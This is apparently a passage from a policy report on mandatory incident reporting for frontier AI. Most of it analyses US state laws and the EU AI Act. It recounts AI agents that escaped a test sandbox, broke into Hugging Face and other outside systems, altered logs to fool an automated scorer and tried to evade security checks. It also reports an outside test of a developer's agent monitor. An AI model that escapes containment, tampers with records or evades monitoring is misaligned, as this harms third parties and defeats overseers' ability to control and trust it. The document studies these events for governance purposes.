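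OpenAI was still allowing outside scrutiny that month. On 22 October METR published the results of a three-week test of the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had found several new weaknesses in the system. But even if OpenAI's account of the dismissals is entirely accurate, other employees may now be more cautious with outside testers. They might answer a direct question but not mention a problem the tester has not asked about. OceanGate's director of marine operations could at least complain to a federal agency, although it failed to investigate. An agreement between a developer and a private tester gives employees no such protection unless the developer agrees to include it.

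### What remained up to the companies

Developers have sometimes volunteered information that made them look bad. In September OpenAI announced that it had stopped work on a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, which had shown high levels of deception, according to Sanger. Less than two months after Anthropic's chief executive had called on the industry to slow down, the company let METR publish its estimate that Anthropic was speeding up. Neither decision fits a simple model in which firms reveal only good news. Both companies had a reputation for caution to maintain, and Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, which may have made openness more valuable to it.

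Governments cannot assume that a company with worse news to report, or less interest in its reputation, would do the same. Companies that scored poorly on the 2023 commitments had published little about their conduct. Voluntary disclosures are therefore likely to be most complete for the developers most willing to cooperate, who may not be the most dangerous.

Comparing companies is also hard. METR's November assessment covers only Anthropic, so officials have no equivalent study of whether OpenAI or Google is accelerating at a similar rate. If each company decides what to measure and which version of a model to share, even honest disclosures may not show what is happening across the industry. A disclosure duty could require every large developer to report the same few measurements on the same dates. These reports would contain much less detail than METR obtained, but officials could see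 which company was moving fastest and ask it for more detail.

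## AI incidents of 2026: what governments were told, and when

OpenAI and Anthropic could choose when to let METR study their models, but in the summer of 2026 both also had to account for accidents. In the most serious one, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the breach a "warning shot" for the company and the world.

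### From the first warning to the public report

OpenAI had its first warning about eight weeks before it realised that its agents were responsible. According to OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, one of its teams noticed in late May that an agent was exchanging messages with others and that agents were reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to agents taking a hacking test. The staff on call advised that the test did not have to stop.

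On 4 July the agents' activity disabled an internal service, and the next day security staff found that agents had taken control of it. The staff closed the gaps they had found, and on 6 July OpenAI told the software's supplier about the flaw. Testing resumed on 7 July. OpenAI says the leaders handling the incident did not realise that the agents' messages to each other mattered, although another team had seen such messages in May. The main break-in at Hugging Face took place between 11 and 13 July.

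Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July without naming OpenAI. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July an alert about OpenAI's own systems set off an investigation, and on 20 July the two companies compared evidence and found they were probably looking at the same incident. OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that it was responsible.

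| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI knew | What officials knew | What the public knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | One team had seen agents exchange messages and reach the internet | Nothing on record | Nothing |
| 5 July | Agents had taken control of an internal service | Nothing on record | Nothing |
| 16 July | Only what Hugging Face had published about the breach | The same | An AI agent had attacked Hugging Face |
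| 20–21 July | Its own agents were responsible | The White House heard before the announcement | OpenAI's responsibility, from 21 July |
| 5–10 August | More of the history, from its investigation | California legislators heard testimony | The agents' activity had begun in May |
| 26 August | Staff had missed or misjudged earlier signs | The published report, and anything OpenAI had told them privately | The published report |

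OpenAI told the Trump administration before it told the public, according to an unnamed person cited in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *ChatGPT owner says AI acted on its own* (2026). OpenAI linked its agents to the breach only on 20 July, so it must have given any such briefing about its own role within about a day. According to Reuters' *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue* (2026), a White House official said on 23 July that Michael Kratsios, the president's top technology adviser, had received a briefing and was monitoring the situation. OpenAI also said it had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

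The United States has no system that obliges developers to disclose dangerous AI behaviour when they discover it, as CNA explained in September, so OpenAI's consultation with the government was informal. It worked quickly once OpenAI understood what had happened. It is not publicly known whether the White House also heard about the warning signs of May and June, which OpenAI may not yet have connected. By 24 July neither company had publicly given the exact date of the attack, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026).

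Almost everything known about what OpenAI's staff noticed comes from OpenAI. METR and Redwood Research published an independent report on the agents' behaviour, also on 26 August, but it covered only events from late June to 13 July. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, the two organisations had agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, or how effectively the company investigated and fixed the problem. Their report therefore can't confirm who at OpenAI knew what, or when.

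### Did California law require a report?

California requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. The law covers four categories of incident, and the laws in New York and Illinois use the same definition. Three require actual harm, such as bodily injury, and do not apply to the Hugging Face breach. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, examined the fourth category shortly after OpenAI's announcement and found it unclear whether the company had to report the breach.

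The fourth category covers a model that uses "deceptive techniques" against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The model must also do this "outside the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

In July the evidence of deception was thin. The agents had got past restrictions and tried to pass OpenAI's test with stolen information, but Arnold and Llerena noted that they might simply have used every available means of solving the task. No outside party had reported whether the agents tried to hide what they were doing. A month later METR and Redwood found that agents had tried to hide it by altering records of their own activity, mainly to convince the test's automated scorer that they had found their answers legitimately (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish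 reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

Metz and Stone reported that the agents also tried to avoid OpenAI's automated security checks. This fits the wording of the law much better than tricking a scorer, which OpenAI could argue is cheating in an exam rather than subverting a developer's monitoring. The case for deception was therefore considerably stronger by the end of August than when Arnold and Llerena wrote.

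Arnold and Llerena thought the evaluation element was arguably met too. OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking inside a closed environment and, as far as they knew, had not planned for an attack on a real company. KQED disagreed, saying the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. The wording seems to favour Arnold and Llerena, because it excludes only evaluations designed to elicit "this behavior", meaning the deception, and OpenAI was testing for hacking.

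Arnold and Llerena considered catastrophic risk the hardest element to satisfy. The law concerns events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The breach injured nobody and did limited financial harm. They also noted that most improvements in AI capabilities raise the potential consequences of an agent's actions to some degree. However, the law requires only conduct that demonstrates an increased risk, not an actual catastrophe. OpenAI's own report says that the agents' abilities "represent a critical shift in the security landscape", which an official could cite as evidence of a material increase.

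A developer has to report only if all three elements are met. A lawyer who thought each was 70% likely to be met, independently of the others, would put the chance that the duty applied at about one in three (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7).

On 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the state's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold". Sixteen days later, OpenAI, METR and Redwood published their evidence that the agents had altered records. The office may have known more than the public did, but the sequence illustrates Arnold and Llerena's main objection to the test, which is that officials often cannot tell whether an agent was deceptive, or whether the risk has risen, until they have the information that a report is meant to supply.

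OpenAI had not settled the question either. Its witness at the hearing, the security specialist John Lindsay, said he could not yet give a legal classification because the investigation was unfinished, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). The law, as published by CounselStack, gives a developer 15 days to report an incident after "discovering" it. If the duty applied and OpenAI discovered the incident on 20 July, the deadline had passed six days before Lindsay spoke.

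### When a report would have been useful

Officials would have learned little from a report due on 4 August. Existing laws require hardly more than a date and a brief summary, as Arnold and Llerena point out, and OpenAI had already published more than that on 21 July. A report could have made a difference if an earlier event had started the reporting period, depending on which event it was.

| Event that OpenAI noticed | Report due 15 days later | Timing relative to the main break-in |
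|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised messages and internet access, about 26 May | 10 June | A month before |
| Monitoring alert, 27 June | 12 July | During it |
| Loss of control over an internal service, 5 July | 20 July | A week after |
| Link to Hugging Face, 20 July | 4 August | Three weeks after |

The three earlier events were even less likely than the breach to meet California's definition. Covering them would have required a different rule, such as a duty to report any case in which an agent reaches the internet without permission. OpenAI could also have argued that the company had not "discovered" something only one team had seen.

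It is unclear whether officials would have made good use of a report in June. OpenAI's security staff thought their repairs of early July were good enough to resume testing, and agents found another way to the internet the next day. An official would have needed to be more sceptical than the company's experts. But to write the report, someone at OpenAI would have had to find out what other teams had seen. If the leaders handling the July incident had known about the messages in May, they might have paused testing for longer. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some of the early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

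### What OpenAI had not noticed

In September an independent German researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, found that OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face accounts and sent unusual files to the company's servers as early as 13 May. Reuters' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* reports that other researchers agreed the files looked like an attempt to find a way in, though they saw no evidence that it succeeded. OpenAI replied that it had already disclosed the 13 May event and had privately told Hugging Face about the new findings. Its August report described an agent using an exposed Hugging Face credential that day to look for a file, but the researchers thought the probing went further.

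Outside researchers also linked OpenAI's agents to activity on a dormant German wiki and on RubyGems, a repository of software packages. According to Reuters, OpenAI acknowledged some of these incidents only after outsiders had reported them publicly. Two people familiar with the RubyGems case said OpenAI's staff learned their AI was responsible only when the Nightingale Collective, an AI safety group, found the activity, so OpenAI may not have been concealing that incident.

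A disclosure law would not have revealed the RubyGems activity before the Nightingale Collective discovered it, because OpenAI did not know about it, just as Tarn Ammonia did not know about its unsurveyed tank. OpenAI also did not know about the Hugging Face breach until a week after it happened. To cover events like these, the law would have to require companies to monitor their agents, which OpenAI has asked California to require, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

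The signs of May and June were different because some employees had seen them. As with the 737 MAX, the information had not reached the people who needed it. Nothing published so far shows that anyone at OpenAI deliberately kept the signs from their superiors or from the government.

OpenAI knowingly withheld some facts. It redacted parts of its August report and, as Forlini noted, left out the specific instructions it had given the agents. Those instructions would help outsiders judge whether the agents misbehaved spontaneously or under pressure from how OpenAI had set the task. The company did not respond to Forlini's question about the omission. A duty to disclose would be most effective for facts like these, because the company already has them.

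### Anthropic's intrusions and the visa applications

After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched about 141,000 logs from its own cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations. Kyla Guru, who works on cyber threats at Anthropic, told the California hearing that an outside firm running the tests had left the internet connection open by mistake, while Anthropic had told the model it had no internet access. The organisations had names very similar to those of the invented targets in the test. Guru said that the model had not broken out of a closed environment, and that Anthropic had stopped the tests, notified the organisations and asked an outside group to review the incidents.

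Guru added that one of the models involved was not a frontier model. California's reporting duty covers only frontier models, so it could not have applied to that model, regardless of how serious the intrusion was.

When OpenAI made its announcement, KQED asked how often models had gone rogue at companies that decided not to mention it, and observed that nobody in Sacramento or Washington could say. Within weeks, Anthropic and Meta had both disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Anthropic had not known about its own cases, and found them only because OpenAI's announcement prompted it to look. Airlines had shared no such warning with one another before the Dulles crash of 1974. A confidential report to a state office would have prompted Anthropic to look only if the office had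 passed on a warning.

Anthropic's agents also submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during testing between May and August, according to a New York Times report cited by MeriTalk (2026). The department received the applications, but an incomplete form doesn't in itself show that an AI agent filled it in. Officials can therefore have evidence of an incident and still depend on the developer to explain it. Anthropic's search of its cybersecurity logs might have missed the applications if the agents had been working on a different kind of task.

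Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said in October that the government had "immediately" told Anthropic to help the affected organisations and repair their systems. He did not say how officials had learned of the applications. Clayton, who also leads a White House task force on AI, cited the case as a reason to consider compulsory reporting.

### Requests for more information

Legislators had to ask for information that the White House had received unprompted. On 31 July, ten days after OpenAI's announcement, Democrats on the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) wrote to request a briefing. At the California hearing, Assemblymember Jeff Gonzalez complained that legislators were hearing about problems only after an incident. The chair, Jacqui Irwin, replied that she kept up by talking regularly with company representatives and inviting them in for briefings. The informal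 consultation she was recommending more of might well help a legislator who knows what to ask, but before July few legislators would have thought to ask OpenAI whether its agents were leaving one another messages.

In early August, 15 state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI asking for more details (Otto 2026, *OpenAI*). On 24 August, Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena, which, unlike a letter, OpenAI could not simply ignore. California's attorney general also opened an investigation.

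OpenAI's report of 26 August did not satisfy Josh Hawley, the Republican chair of a Senate subcommittee on disaster management. According to Reuters, he wrote in a letter of 9 September that the decision to continue testing after staff had detected rogue behaviour was "reckless". He also complained that OpenAI had "redacted many important details". Solender and Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that he gave OpenAI until 1 October to answer 16 questions and provide a wide range of documents. Hawley could ask such precise questions only because OpenAI had admitted missing the earlier signs.

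European officials had stronger powers, but only from August, after the breach. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that the AI Office sent its first requests for information that month, but not to every provider. Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, said this was because the Commission had already had close dialogue with some of them. A developer that talked to officials could apparently avoid a formal request, at least at first.

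In October Euronews reported that the EU AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about the Hugging Face breach and Anthropic's three intrusions, after judging the documents the companies had provided voluntarily to be insufficient. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews report, the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. The AI Office's judgement is rare direct evidence of a gap between what companies volunteer and what an authority needs. The requests do not imply that either company broke the law.

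Lawyers dispute whether the AI Act applies, because both companies were testing their models when the incidents happened. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". An unnamed Commission official agreed that the AI Office would not enforce the Act during testing, but argued that it becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. On this reading, the AI Office could enforce the Act over the breach, because it affected Hugging Face customers in the EU, but probably not over the signs that OpenAI's staff saw in late May.

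## What frontier AI laws require developers to report

In October 2023, three months after companies made the first White House commitments, President Biden tried to make some reporting compulsory. His executive order on AI relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence, including the power to demand information. The order required companies to tell the federal government if they were training or planned to train a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, such as multiplications. For models trained mainly on biological data such as DNA sequences, the threshold was a thousand times lower.

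These companies had to describe their training plans and their security against theft. They had to say who held each model's weights, the numbers produced by training and needed to run the model. They also had to share the results of tests in which people tried to make the model do something dangerous. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed to collect this information by first having companies report each quarter any qualifying training run under way or planned for the next six months. The department would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them and seven days to answer any follow-up.

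Under this rule, officials would have heard about the most powerful models before training began, whether or not the companies ever released them. Commerce never finalised it and had got no further than a pilot survey when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The duty to report, which rested on an order that any president could cancel alone, had lasted less than 15 months.

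### Three state laws and the EU AI Act

The California Legislature acted next with *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53. In it, legislators found that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

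New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a replacement text in March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The new text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, closely follows California's law. Illinois enacted SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in July 2026. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027, but Illinois delays some duties for another year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

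The EU AI Act has placed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. Its strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes a model has if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, details how to comply. Companies that don't sign it must show in another way that they comply.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) | EU (AI Act and code) |
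|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers that have trained, or begun training, a model above 10²⁶ operations. Those with yearly revenue above $500 million are "large" and have most of the duties | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Nearly the same as California | Companies that put a systemic-risk model on the EU market |
| Trigger | Releasing a model, the end of each quarter, a critical safety incident | The same, plus registration every two years | The same, plus yearly registration and a yearly audit | Reaching the threshold or expecting to, releasing a model, a serious incident, a request from the AI Office |
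| Content | Published safety framework and model reports, summaries of risks from internal use, a short incident report | The same, plus ownership and contact details | The same as New York, plus an audit report | Notice of the model, technical documents, incident reports. The code adds a safety framework and a detailed report on each model |
| Deadline for incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The same as New York | "Without undue delay", which the code sets at 2 to 15 days |
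| Recipient | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security. Incident reports also go to the Attorney General | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate |
| Confidentiality | Incident reports and internal-use summaries exempt from public records law | The same | The same, plus unredacted audit reports | Officials must protect trade secrets and other confidential information |
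| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | The same as New York | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with the framework and audit duties from 2028 | 2 August 2025, with fines from 2 August 2026 |

California's 15-day reporting period starts when a developer "discovers" a critical safety incident. In New York and Illinois, the 72-hour period starts once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. The reasonable-belief standard makes it harder to delay a report while lawyers decide how to classify an event, as OpenAI was still doing three weeks after it learned of its part in the Hugging Face breach.

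The states can fine only large developers for failing to report. A company with $400 million in revenue that trains a model above the threshold must report a critical safety incident, but none of the three acts sets a fine if it doesn't. For such a company, the duty is not much stronger than a voluntary commitment. Even for a company that only just counts as large, a $1 million fine is 0.2% of yearly revenue. The EU's maximum fine rises with turnover, so a company with €10 billion in turnover could face a fine of €300 million.

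The state laws also cover fewer events than the code does. A developer must report the theft of a model's weights to the states only if the theft leads to death or injury, or if the model then causes a catastrophe. A foreign government could therefore copy the weights of the most capable American model without the developer having to report it under any of the three acts. A developer that has signed the EU code must report the theft of weights within five days, whether or not anyone is hurt.

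The state laws largely leave follow-up reports to the developer, which "may" amend its first report if it learns more about an incident. The EU code requires an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution. OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face breach changed a great deal between July and late August, so a single early report would soon have been out of date.

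### Models below the threshold

Legislators chose computing power as a test because it can separate the few most advanced developers from everyone else. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written in late 2024, argued that the most capable language models had consistently been those trained with the most computing power. New dangers would therefore probably appear first in the largest models, and regulators could leave smaller companies alone.

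Two years later, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave outsiders a reason to doubt this when he disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Many had used far fewer, according to the Chinese technology news site IT之家 in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said that some of the models trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations had advanced the frontier of AI capabilities, in remarks reported in IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*.

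This does not exempt Anthropic as a company. Under the California and New York laws, a frontier developer is anyone who "has trained, or initiated the training of" at least one model above the threshold. Kaplan's word "most" suggests that at least one Claude model crossed it, and Anthropic's revenue is well above $500 million. But most of the reporting duties apply to each model separately. The table compares two models that a large developer trained separately, one above the threshold and one below it.

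| Duty or protection | Model above 10²⁶ | Model below 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| Cover the model in the published safety framework | Yes | No |
| Publish a report when releasing it | Yes | No |
| Send summaries of risks from using it internally | Yes | No |
| Report a critical safety incident | Yes | No, though California and Illinois encourage it |
| Protect employees who warn the authorities of catastrophic danger from it | Yes, in California and Illinois | Yes, in California |

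All three states define a catastrophic risk as one from a frontier model, so developers need not report a disaster under these acts if a smaller model caused it. If a Claude model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations, just below the frontier threshold, carried out a cyberattack that cost $2 billion, the acts would not require Anthropic to tell anyone, although other laws might. Similarly, the reporting rule did not cover Tarn Ammonia's shallow cracks because they were half a millimetre under the legal depth.

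The employee protections reach further in California because that part of SB 53 uses the term "foundation model", which has no minimum size. An Anthropic safety employee who saw a catastrophic danger in a smaller model could report it to the Attorney General, even though the company would have no duty to do so. But if a developer had never begun training a model above the threshold, SB 53 would impose no duties on it and its employees would not have this protection. A developer efficient enough to stay below the threshold could build highly capable models without being covered by the law.

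Under the statutes, a model's total computing power includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. If a developer trains a model with 7 × 10²⁵ operations and then applies two rounds of reinforcement learning at 2 × 10²⁵ each, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶ and the model is covered. The count restarts at zero for a new model trained from scratch. The exemption for Claude models therefore holds only if Anthropic's figures include all the computing power that must be counted under the statutes.

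The state laws do not mention the computing power a developer uses to generate training material for a new model with an older one. Such material can greatly improve a small model, yet a developer could argue that none of the computing power used to generate it counts toward the new model's total. The European Commission's guidelines on the AI Act generally do count it.

Kaplan's data also show that the scale of training can be a poor guide to which models are more capable. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7) predicted text almost equally well after the first stage of training, but they scored 130, 133 and 140 on the index of test results that Anthropic uses, IT之家 reports. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better than its o3 model but scored 137 against o3's 149, because o3 had gained more from reinforcement learning. Kaplan was arguing against limits based on text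 prediction, not computing power, and the state laws do count reinforcement learning. But a threshold based on computing power could likewise cover a weaker model while missing a stronger one.

Officials could not easily have discovered the problem themselves, because developers usually keep their training figures secret from competitors. Four days before Kaplan's post, David Sacks, until recently a White House adviser on AI, put leading frontier models at roughly 10²⁷ operations, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). He may be right about other companies, but his figure was more than ten times the true one for most of that year's Claude models.

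McCandlish also said that relying on the 10²⁶ threshold had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. He can't be certain, because he acknowledged that Anthropic does not know how much computing power its competitors use. According to IT之家, Anthropic called 10²⁶ a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has proposed lowering the threshold to 10²⁵. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most other developers because he thinks Anthropic trains its models more efficiently. Anthropic's proposal is better evidence of a gap than a rival's complaint would be, because the lower threshold would cover more of Anthropic's own products.

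The EU already uses a threshold of 10²⁵, and the Commission can also classify a model below that level as a systemic risk, for example because of its abilities or its number of users. The states have no equivalent power. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to change the definitions, but only the legislature can change them. The department must consider whether a developer can tell in advance that a model will be covered, and whether outsiders can check. Developers can readily predict whether a model will cross a computing threshold because they plan training runs in advance, but outsiders can't easily check while the figures stay secret.

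### Models that stay inside the company

The state laws require a developer to publish a report on a frontier model when it deploys the model. They define deployment as making the model available to a third party, but letting an outside tester use it does not count, and neither does using it inside the company. The quarterly summary is therefore the states' main source of information about an unreleased model.

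One sentence in SB 53 requires a large developer to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use of its frontier models. The summary does not have to name the models or include when staff began using them, what the models may do without human approval, or how much AI is speeding up the company's research. The default interval is three months, but in California a developer can choose another reasonable schedule by notifying the office, whereas in New York the state's office has to agree to it.

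Polinsky and Shavell's model predicts a problem with requiring companies to report any assessment they have made, since a company can avoid reporting by not making one. The drafters partly closed this gap by requiring large developers to publish a framework describing how they assess and manage the risks of internal use. A developer can be fined for not following its framework, but it writes the framework itself and can decide how often and how thoroughly to assess these risks.

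A summary can also be accurate but uninformative. For instance, Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 was consistent with its private estimate of the research speedup but much vaguer. A quarterly summary worded like the public version would probably comply with SB 53. The law forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk unless they are reasonable and made in good faith. It does not let the Office of Emergency Services demand the full assessment.

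Another weakness is the delay in reporting. If a company begins using a new model on 2 January and assesses it that week, the summary may not reach the state until the end of March. By then the model could have spent almost three months writing the company's code and running its experiments. Under the Commerce Department's abandoned rule, officials would have learned about the model up to six months before training began.

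Kwon and Casper's circular problem, in which a regulator needs information to show that it has authority to ask for information, is especially severe here. To show that a developer wrongly failed to send a summary, California would have to show that the model passed 10²⁶ operations, that the company used it internally, and that the company assessed its risks. Outsiders cannot see any of these facts while the model is unreleased. New York would also need to show that someone developed, deployed or operated the model at least partly in the state. The company has to come forward first, as the law intends, but officials have few ways to notice if it does not.

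New York and Illinois require large developers to register. In New York, the registration form must name the company's owners and its contacts for official inquiries, and the state will publish a list of the companies that have filed. The statute does not require companies to list their models, but New York's office can require other information on the form and write rules that add reporting duties. It could therefore ask each company for a confidential list of its models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, including unreleased ones, without a new law. SB 53 gives California's office no comparable general power.

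Employees are the other possible source. SB 53 forbids developers to retaliate against employees responsible for dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a catastrophic danger to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a suitable colleague. An engineer on another team who noticed such a danger would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. SB 53 also does not protect reports to private testers such as METR. If OpenAI's three dismissed researchers had taken the same concerns to the Attorney General instead, they would have had a clearer claim to protection.

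European law has a different gap, because the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models depend mainly on a company placing the model on the EU market. The Act's preamble indicates that these duties do not cover a model used purely for internal processes, as long as those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, which may be well before release. It is unclear whether this duty applies to a model that the company never intends to sell in Europe.

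### Who may read the reports

Suppose a developer reports in a quarterly summary to California that its AI agents now carry out most of its safety testing. An official who finds this alarming may want to alert the governor, the legislature or the federal government. SB 53 allows the Office of Emergency Services to pass on reports of critical safety incidents and reports from employees, but its sharing clause does not mention the summaries. Another clause requires the office to restrict them to staff with a "specific need to know". The office is part of the governor's administration and might decide that the governor has such a need, but the law does not clearly permit it to send a summary to Washington.

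Illinois has the same omission. New York's law expressly lets its office send incident reports and summaries to other government bodies, and those copies stay exempt from public records requests. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) also notes that the office can share incident reports. New York's approach is better suited to a risk that crosses state borders, because a federal security agency may be the only body able to respond.

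None of the three laws requires officials to pass a serious report upward. Officials "may" do so, but in California and Illinois they must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security. Warnings in the Post Office and Grenfell cases were lost at this same step. Even if a developer complied fully, the governor might learn nothing until the yearly report, which will contain only anonymous, combined information about incidents. California's first yearly report is due on 1 January 2027, New York's a year later and Illinois's a year after that.

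The laws also don't provide for warning other developers. When OpenAI announced its breach, Anthropic searched its own records and found three intrusions. If OpenAI had instead filed a confidential report in California, SB 53 would have let the state inform other officials, but the law has no provision for telling Anthropic. A state office could perhaps issue a general warning without naming the company, although rivals might guess which one it was.

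Federal rules could eventually replace the state reporting rules. All three laws allow a developer to follow an equivalent federal standard for incident reporting once the state has approved it. New York would still receive a copy of every report, while California's law does not require one. The standard can be a guidance document, so if California approved a voluntary federal guideline and a developer chose to follow it, breaking the guideline would violate state law. CAISSI's October guidance on control incidents might be a candidate, since it covers near misses that SB 53 leaves out, but California would have to find it at least substantially equivalent to its own rules.

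Understanding the reports takes expertise that few state offices have. California's Office of Emergency Services mainly coordinates responses to disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes, and Illinois also chose an emergency agency. These offices are used to acting quickly, but SB 53 doesn't require the California office to employ anyone who understands how AI models work. New York's Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers, has long handled confidential filings and already requires financial companies to report cyberattacks within 72 hours. New York and Illinois will also charge large developers for the cost of running their programs, while SB 53 includes no such fee.

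The job moves of one group of experts suggest that the skill is scarce. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, lists 13 writers and five advisers. By publication, one writer had joined California's Office of Emergency Services, which should help the office understand what developers send. Another writer had joined Anthropic, and an adviser had joined OpenAI.

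From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to have an independent auditor check each year whether they are following the law's safety and transparency rules. The auditor sees unredacted documents, may not have a financial interest in the company, and may not be paid according to the result. These rules prevent the most obvious conflicts of interest, but the company still chooses its auditor and can pick a different one the next year. Auditors' dependence on the companies they audited was central to the false reports in Gujarat. The state also receives only a copy of the audit that the company has redacted, so officials may have to judge the company's safety without seeing the auditor's full findings.

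### California's first year

SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, but the number of reports is a poor way to judge it so far because the law does not require the state to publish anything about the incidents it has reviewed until 1 January 2027. The clearest public evidence of how officials apply the law is from August, when the Office of Emergency Services told legislators that the Hugging Face breach, the year's most serious known AI incident, had not met the threshold for reporting.

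Ziosi and colleagues reviewed the law in November 2026, about a year after it passed. They say it was meant to produce evidence so that legislators would not have to choose between acting too early on guesses and acting too late to prevent harm. They note that risks that had been hypothetical were documented that year, when models exploited unknown software flaws and broke into outside databases. As California begins implementing the law, they write, it still faces basic choices, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed safety frameworks should be and how officials should sort information about incidents.

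Scott Singer and his coauthors call SB 53 a critical first step but conclude that California will need to make sure the government gets "sufficient information on serious incidents". They say the state will also need better ways to evaluate models and a response to AI that can fully automate AI research. Singer, the lead writer, helped write the 2025 California policy report that first outlined the law's approach, so these criticisms come from people who want the law to succeed.

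A low count in January would be hard to interpret. It could mean that frontier models rarely deceive their developers in dangerous ways, that companies are not reporting when they should, or that the incidents involved models trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations or caused too little harm to count. Danish air traffic controllers filed only 15 reports a year until a change in the rules showed that they had been underreporting. SB 53 encourages developers to send voluntary reports about smaller models, and California could make its figure more informative by also publishing how many of these it received.

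## The case for compulsory reporting of frontier AI, and the objections

The gaps in SB 53 matter only if governments should be compelling developers to report in the first place. The argument that they should has four premises:

1. Governments need certain facts about frontier AI before it causes serious harm.
2. Voluntary channels do not reliably supply those facts.
3. A legal duty would supply them.
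4. The gain is worth more than the cost.

Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, wants governments to make developers report their models' capabilities, incidents and stocks of hardware. In the California policy report, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues favour a narrower system that covers harmful events once models are in use. Kolt and colleagues argue at length for the first premise but do not insist that reporting be compulsory, because their scheme could rest on either promises or law.

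### Why governments would need the facts early

Barnett's case for early reporting depends on how easily people can copy a model. A developer may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train a frontier model but only a few to run it. Ordinary training leaves many copies on different machines, and nobody yet knows how to prove to another government that every copy is gone. Officials who learn of a dangerous model after training have therefore missed their easiest chance to prevent the danger.

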